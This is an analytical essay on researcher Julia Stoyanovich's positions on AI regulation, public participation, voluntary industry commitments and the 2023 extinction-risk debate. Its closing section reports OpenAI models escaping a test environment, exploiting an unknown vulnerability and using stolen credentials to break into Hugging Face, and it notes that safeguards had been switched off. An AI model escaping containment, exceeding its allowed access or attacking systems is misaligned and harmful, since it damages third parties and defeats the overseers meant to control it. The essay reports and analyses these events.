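By February 2026 Stoyanovich was proposing machine-readable labels for official statistics. In a talk at UN headquarters to senior officials from national statistical agencies, she argued that AI systems now take in official figures and repeat them without attribution or context. Someone who asks about a country's GDP may get a confident answer that mixes outdated releases, ignores revisions and leaves out the uncertainty. NYU Tandon reports that she recommended labels stating each figure's provenance, vintage, uncertainty and conditions of use.

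Suppose an agency first estimates growth at 2% and later revises it to 1%. If each figure is labeled with its publication date and a note that it may be revised, an AI system can choose the newer one and tell the user where it came from. Without the labels, the system may have only two conflicting numbers. Stoyanovich warned that mistakes would matter more as AI agents begin to act on the figures.

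This plan avoids some of the difficulties with hiring labels. A statistical agency usually knows when it published a number and how uncertain it is, and has little reason to hide either. Length is less of a problem because software can read a long label. But the plan still needs cooperation from AI developers, because the agency does not control the AI system, which may ignore the label or drop it from the answer. Stoyanovich accepted that officials lose control of data once they release it, and she called for ways to report errors to them.

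### Why she wants the public to decide

Disclosure informs people of a system's purpose, but somebody must first choose that purpose. Stoyanovich told the Council that data and algorithms cannot settle such choices. She later said more bluntly, "There's simply no formula for values," in a 2022 talk at the Midway Jewish Center, which Sinai and Synapses published.

A cut-off score shows what she means. A cut-off of 60 might let through 90 of 100 good candidates and 200 unsuitable ones, while a cut-off of 70 might let through 70 good candidates and 80 unsuitable ones. An analyst can calculate these figures, but they don't settle whether avoiding 120 wasted interviews is worth turning away 20 more good candidates. The employer and the applicants are likely to disagree about that, because the employer pays for the interviews and the applicants bear the rejections.

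Stoyanovich doesn't think experts should decide for the public how these systems operate. On an October 2025 episode of Marc Lesser's podcast *No Such Thing*, she said that even smart and well-meaning people could not take that decision upon themselves. "That's not our choice. It's everybody's," she said (Lesser, 2025, *Greedy Algorithms, Public Goods*, NYU Tandon). Everybody cannot vote on every cut-off, and her Senate statement allowed for this by saying that people could take part through representatives they trust.

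She thought the process of writing New York's hiring rules fell well short of this standard. She told DCWP that vendors, employers and firms hoping to sell audits dominated the discussion, while the people the law was meant to protect had not been "heard prominently". In the 2022 talk she said that job seekers were not represented at all.

The stronger version leaves out some of their advocates. In November 2020 twelve groups, including the Legal Aid Society and the National Employment Law Project, told the Council that they could not support the bill as drafted, in a letter published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2020). The following April, in S.T.O.P.'s *Intro 1894-2020* (2021), labor and civil society groups asked for a complete moratorium on the tools instead of the bias audit. The Council passed a law built around the audit anyway. The New York Civil Liberties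 Union later testified at the same DCWP hearing as Stoyanovich.

They also opposed the bill she supported and wanted to stop the tools she hoped to improve. Her principle doesn't guarantee the policy she prefers, because a public that decides how to use hiring software may decide not to use it. She would have to accept that decision, since she had told the Council that the debate should include where not to use such systems.

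### Teaching people enough to take part

Stoyanovich has argued since 2020 that a disclosure law needs an informed public, and she has tried to help inform it. That autumn, her center held three one-hour online workshops on the hiring bill with Queens Public Library, which drew nearly 100 people. It also held a public forum with a live audience of 140. In all, more than 300 people took part in the center's events within ten weeks. One participant asked how applicants could find out whether an employer uses AI, which they could learn from a label on the job posting.

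The NYU Center for Responsible AI called its audience a broad and diverse cross-section of New Yorkers, but its report doesn't break that audience down by income, race or language. People who choose to attend a workshop on algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbors. The report gives good reason to think that some residents want to know more, but it is weak evidence of what New Yorkers as a whole want.

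The center also developed a free course, We Are AI, with the library and Peer 2 Peer University, an education nonprofit. In *We Are AI*, Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues (2025) describe five 90-minute sessions in which small groups learn with a facilitator who need not be an expert. Participants write recipes for chicken noodle soup and discuss whose is best, which depends on whether they are cooking for a café or a child. They then ask the same question about algorithms. In the last session, they consider a fictional child welfare agency that uses software to assess the risk to children.

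In 2023, the researchers surveyed two groups of librarians and other staff at New York University before and after the course. Participants' average rating of their own understanding, on a ten-point scale, rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in the first group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the second. Only 12 people in the first group and 18 in the second completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and nobody tested what participants had learned. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. More encouragingly, two librarians from the first group went on to teach the second, so the course can spread without its creators teaching it.

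Several participants wanted "concrete" steps they could take to influence how society uses AI. The researchers proposed a new module on this, suggesting that people could begin with local or state government. Stoyanovich also helps lead the New York AI Exchange, which she describes as a forum where educators, technologists, policymakers and citizens can share experiences and shape how AI is taught and governed.

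In her other UN talk of February 2026, to an audience that included young people, she used a children's story she had co-written to argue that people should stay involved when they use AI. In the story, a boy lets an AI system take over his mother's birthday celebration. The results are hollow, and he learns to work with the system instead. According to NYU Tandon, she warned that human accountability begins to dissolve when AI does too much.

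The best outside evidence on the course comes from *Empowering Communities* (2025), for which Huang, Gascó-Hernández and colleagues interviewed 15 Queens Public Library staff members in late 2024. The library had run We Are AI twice for the public, starting in March 2022. Staff said that feedback was generally positive but that some patrons with little knowledge of AI found the course challenging. The library has since added workshops on using ChatGPT to search for jobs and write resumes. Huang and colleagues concluded that the library's programs raised awareness and taught skills but did not yet fully engage citizens in AI initiatives. The only example of civic engagement they identified was a public hearing the library had hosted for the city's task force, and the library had held nothing similar in the last few years.

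## Voluntary commitments and the 2023 debate over long-term risk

Stoyanovich had spent years trying to regulate software that was in use long before ChatGPT. In 2023 the public debate turned to what far more powerful systems might do. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

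The laboratories largely ignored the call for a pause, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including promises to test systems before release, protect their models from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. That fall Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates. Stoyanovich contributed to the forum on "High Impact AI" on November 1.

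### What she counted as high impact

Stoyanovich told the senators that most AI systems are high-impact, for good or ill. Her example of a good impact was radiology, where she thought it would be "irresponsible not to try" combining AI with human expertise. In *The Path to Responsible AI with Julia Stoyanovich of NYU*, Deighan and Diesinger (2024) asked her what responsible AI looks like, and she described one such project. Researchers at New York University and Facebook had developed a method that uses AI to fill in the gaps in a quick MRI scan. Doctors can use the result interchangeably with a full scan, and they remain responsible for the diagnosis.

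Stoyanovich's list of harms for the Senate began with irreversible mistakes. A self-driving car may kill someone, or an autonomous weapon may mistake a civilian in a wheelchair for a motorized combatant. Next came small mistakes that accumulate. If hiring software wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants over 50, an employer with 500 such applicants turns away ten people and probably never notices. But if many employers buy the same software, it may reject those same ten people everywhere they apply.

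She also worried about systems that steer people and then appear to have predicted their behavior. If a job site shows a nurse only nursing jobs, she will apply only for nursing jobs. Stoyanovich's own example was the spread of misinformation, which may polarize voters and threaten democratic institutions. She was also concerned about tools that don't work, such as chatbots that invent evidence and the personality software whose scores changed with the format of a resume.

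Finally, she said that AI does substantial harm to the environment whether or not its predictions are good. Manufacturing the hardware, storing data, training models and running them all contribute. She admitted that nobody had enough information to measure the total, so she asked Congress to order a comprehensive inquiry first. Congress could then use taxes to discourage "unnecessary or unproductive use". Such a tax would be hard to write, because officials would have to decide which uses are unnecessary. A tax on energy or emissions would leave that decision to whoever pays the bill.

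Her claim that *most* systems are high-impact rightly draws attention to older and simpler systems, since even a basic scoring formula can lose someone a job. But it creates a similar difficulty, because a regulator with a limited budget still has to choose where to start. Stoyanovich accepted this in the interview and pointed to Canada's directive on automated decisions. Under the directive, officials consider how severe a harm is, whether it is reversible and how many people it affects, so a toy may need less scrutiny than software that allocates medical care.

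Her statement does not mention extinction or humans losing control of AI, possibly because senators held a separate forum on December 6 titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). Stoyanovich did speak of "catastrophic irreversible harms", but her examples were a car crash and a mistaken shot, each of which might kill one person, whereas the signatories of the May statement had in mind something on the scale of a nuclear war.

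### Why she would not leave it to the companies

Stoyanovich told the Senate that the country could not rely on companies for research and education on responsible AI, just as it could not rely on oil companies for such work on climate change. She wanted federal agencies to fund universities to lead the work, with industry taking part "only as appropriate".

The comparison identifies a real conflict of interest. A company that studies the harms of its own product has a reason to find few of them, and a reason not to publish those it finds. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, whereas researchers outside an AI company may be unable to examine its most capable models at all. Universities therefore need access as well as money. Stoyanovich recognized this when she said that society could not control these tools without sufficient information.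 Her MRI example also shows that a company can contribute to good research when other people can check the results. (She had an interest of her own, too, since federal grants support her research.)

In the January 2024 interview, Stoyanovich said that the producers of large language models should spend the time and money to work out how to control them. She avoided working on such models herself because she did not want to feed the hype or give the companies her data. In NYU Tandon's *The humane response to the robots taking over our world*, she said that everyone who benefits from ChatGPT should at least teach people about it, adding, "We should have legal mandates around this." These remarks can be reconciled with the oil comparison if companies have a duty to make their products safe and pay for public education, while somebody independent decides whether they have done enough. She didn't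 spell out that division of labor for the Senate. But if every independent researcher avoided language models as she did, few people outside the companies would be qualified to judge them.

Her example of a voluntary commitment was the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had just announced, with over $10 million for academic research on the safety of the most advanced models. She called the amount "negligible" compared with the companies' valuations, which were in the trillions of dollars for Google and Microsoft and in the billions for Anthropic and OpenAI. She also called it "grossly insufficient" for the needs of "responsible AI and AI safety research". So she objected to the fund's size, not its subject, even though many of the people worried about extinction work on that subject.

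To raise more, she proposed that companies contribute a substantial portion of their profits to research, education and regulation, perhaps through a "high-impact AI tax" similar to a carbon tax. A 1% levy on a company with annual profits of $50 billion would raise $500 million, fifty times the size of the fund. But a carbon tax works because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same whoever emits it, and AI impact has no such unit. A tax on profits would be easier to calculate, but a company that loses money, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2023, would pay nothing, however widely people used its models.

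### Whether pledges work

The fund's small size shows that the four companies could have given more, but not that voluntary commitments fail. Comparing the fund with the companies' valuations is also harsh, because a valuation reflects what investors think a company is worth rather than what it has available to spend, and because the companies also pay for their own safety research. The fund was a donation. The White House commitments, which Stoyanovich did not discuss in her statement, are a better test of whether voluntary commitments work, because in them the companies promised to behave in certain ways.

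The main argument for such pledges is speed. The White House had its first seven signatories less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law on advanced AI. A pledge may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A company that breaks a public promise therefore risks enforcement, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Enforcement works best for specific promises. The Commission could establish whether a company had published a report it promised, but would struggle to prove that it had failed to "prioritize" research on risks to society.

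In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had by then signed up. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.

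The researchers counted only what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero. Searches for Local Law 144 audits had the same problem. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. Still, they support Stoyanovich's argument better than her own example does. If outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise, the promise does little to protect the public, and only a duty to disclose would change that.

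Stoyanovich was willing to start with imperfect laws. In NVIDIA's *Making Machines Mindful*, an account of another podcast interview, she defended New York's hiring law by saying that "we can only learn how to regulate something if we try regulating". In the interview with Deighan and Diesinger, she said that regulation does not stifle innovation "in any way at all", though she had not researched the question and thought it hard to study because no two places differ only in their rules. The evidence she described can't support such a flat denial. Her better argument was that releasing a product and seeing what happens benefits the few who sell it, while other people bear the burden of putting things right.

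### What she has said about AI taking over

That interview also contains her most direct remarks on the fears behind the 2023 letters. She said that some very vocal people were claiming that AI has a mind of its own and is about to take over. She called this a "problematic narrative" because "it absolves those who stand to benefit, financially and otherwise" from responsibility for mistakes. She thought some of them were fueling the hype for this reason.

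This is a sound warning about excuses, and it follows from her earlier point that software cannot answer for itself, but it is much less convincing as an account of people's motives. She supported it with Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, but many signatories of the extinction statement were academics with no AI product to sell. Believing that AI could escape human control also does not excuse the people who build it, just as someone who keeps a tiger knowing that it may get out is more to blame when it does. The pause letter blamed the laboratories for an "out-of-control race" and said that decisions about whether to take such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a view close to Stoyanovich's own.

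When Diesinger suggested that AI might one day write its own code and improve itself, she replied, "I don't believe that that's the case." She added that people should decide whether they are comfortable with it, and that AI could be useful for dull tasks such as software testing, provided somebody could check the results. Her doubt is harder to defend now. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that by July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced AI were calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. This makes it more important that somebody can check the work, as she required.

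She was also "not a fan" of the term *alignment*, which AI researchers use for the problem of getting a system to do what people want. She thought it implied that machines could do our moral reasoning for us, which she considered neither possible nor desirable. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to settle ethics with a formula, but much alignment research has a narrower aim, such as stopping a model from deceiving its users or cheating on a task. That aim is close to her own requirement that engineers verify a system does what they asked. She said she had no view on OpenAI's "superalignment" project, which aimed to control systems much smarter than people.

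Stoyanovich does not appear to have published a view on the pause letter, on how likely extinction is, or on whether anyone should build superintelligence. When Deighan called existential risk "overhyped" and asked her what the bigger risks were, she named arbitrary decisions and people's lack of control over their data, without saying whether she agreed with him. When Diesinger mentioned the attempts to pause development, she talked instead about the release of ChatGPT, which she considered "extremely irresponsible".

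The open letter Stoyanovich is known to have signed is a third one, the Statement on AI Harms and Policy, from June 2023. It was issued by the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic conference on the social effects of algorithms, and more than 250 people signed it. The signatories cited algorithms that wrongly deny people health care and language models that worsen manipulation, and urged policymakers to use the tools that researchers had already developed. VentureBeat presented the statement as following the two earlier letters. The statement does not mention extinction, but signing it did not mean opposing the others. At least five people, including the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, signed both this statement and the one on extinction.

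### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Other critics were more explicit. The pause letter had cited a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the dangers of language models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. A column in Fortune (2023) argued that the extinction statement drew attention away from propaganda and bias. The columnist suspected that executives had signed it because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing.

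Dan Hendrycks, whose organization published the extinction statement, said in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments and industry should confront the threat to human existence as they grapple with misinformation and malicious use. A policy group with members from several sectors and disciplines agreed that present harms and neglected future risks both deserve urgent attention, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group*. The pause letter also raised concerns about both, including propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, and called for auditing, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

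Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

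This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, which assumes that the public has a fixed capacity for worry. It doesn't settle whether legislators or funders are distracted, because senators have limited time and foundations have limited money. The Senate took up both subjects in the fall of 2023, which suggests that they could share an agenda, though it then passed no comprehensive law on either.

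Stoyanovich has come close to the distraction argument, but about hype over generative AI in general. She told Deighan and Diesinger that the hype was "a blessing and a curse". She said it had made politicians pay attention to regulation but also drew attention to things that "may or may not matter immediately", when simpler tools had been doing documented harm in hiring, lending and housing for years. Her complaint about the takeover story is different, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't bear on it, because people could worry about bias as much as ever and still blame the machine.

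### Laws and escapes in 2026

Some of the 2023 pledges now have counterparts in state law. California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, a tenth of the donation from similar companies that Stoyanovich called negligible.

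These laws create enforceable duties, as she wanted, but they don't follow her approach. She told Deighan and Diesinger that lawmakers should look at who is affected and how, and not regulate "a particular kind of technology that sits inside the box". A law that covers only the largest developers doesn't help an applicant rejected by a small vendor's resume scorer. But it does cover a danger her approach could miss, since a model may do serious damage during testing, before anyone uses it to make a decision about a person.

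The companies' leaders have also changed their positions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July 2026 letter on automated development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option to slow down later. In November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Someone who shares Stoyanovich's distrust of oil companies might welcome the binding rules but object to letting a developer draft them.

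The July letter followed a serious security breach at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16 the company disclosed that unknown autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to a second report in Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own. Two of its models had escaped an internal test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's systems.

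Many people took this as evidence that developers cannot reliably control their models. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* (2026), Anirudh Dinesh blamed "a sequence of poor decisions made by humans". OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that, by its own account, would have detected the intrusion, and somebody had left login credentials in a public dataset. Google then disclosed that its agents had got into three companies' systems through badly configured test environments. Dinesh argued that talk of AI "going rogue" makes engineering failures sound beyond our understanding and helps companies sell more.

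Both readings can be true. People switched off the safeguards, but the models found the unknown vulnerability, and nobody at OpenAI had intended them to attack another company. Stoyanovich does not appear to have commented on the breach. Dinesh's argument resembles the one she made in 2024, which suggests, but does not establish, that she would hold OpenAI responsible. Holding OpenAI responsible would settle who should answer for the damage, but engineers would still have to work out how to contain a model that can escape through a vulnerability they don't know about.
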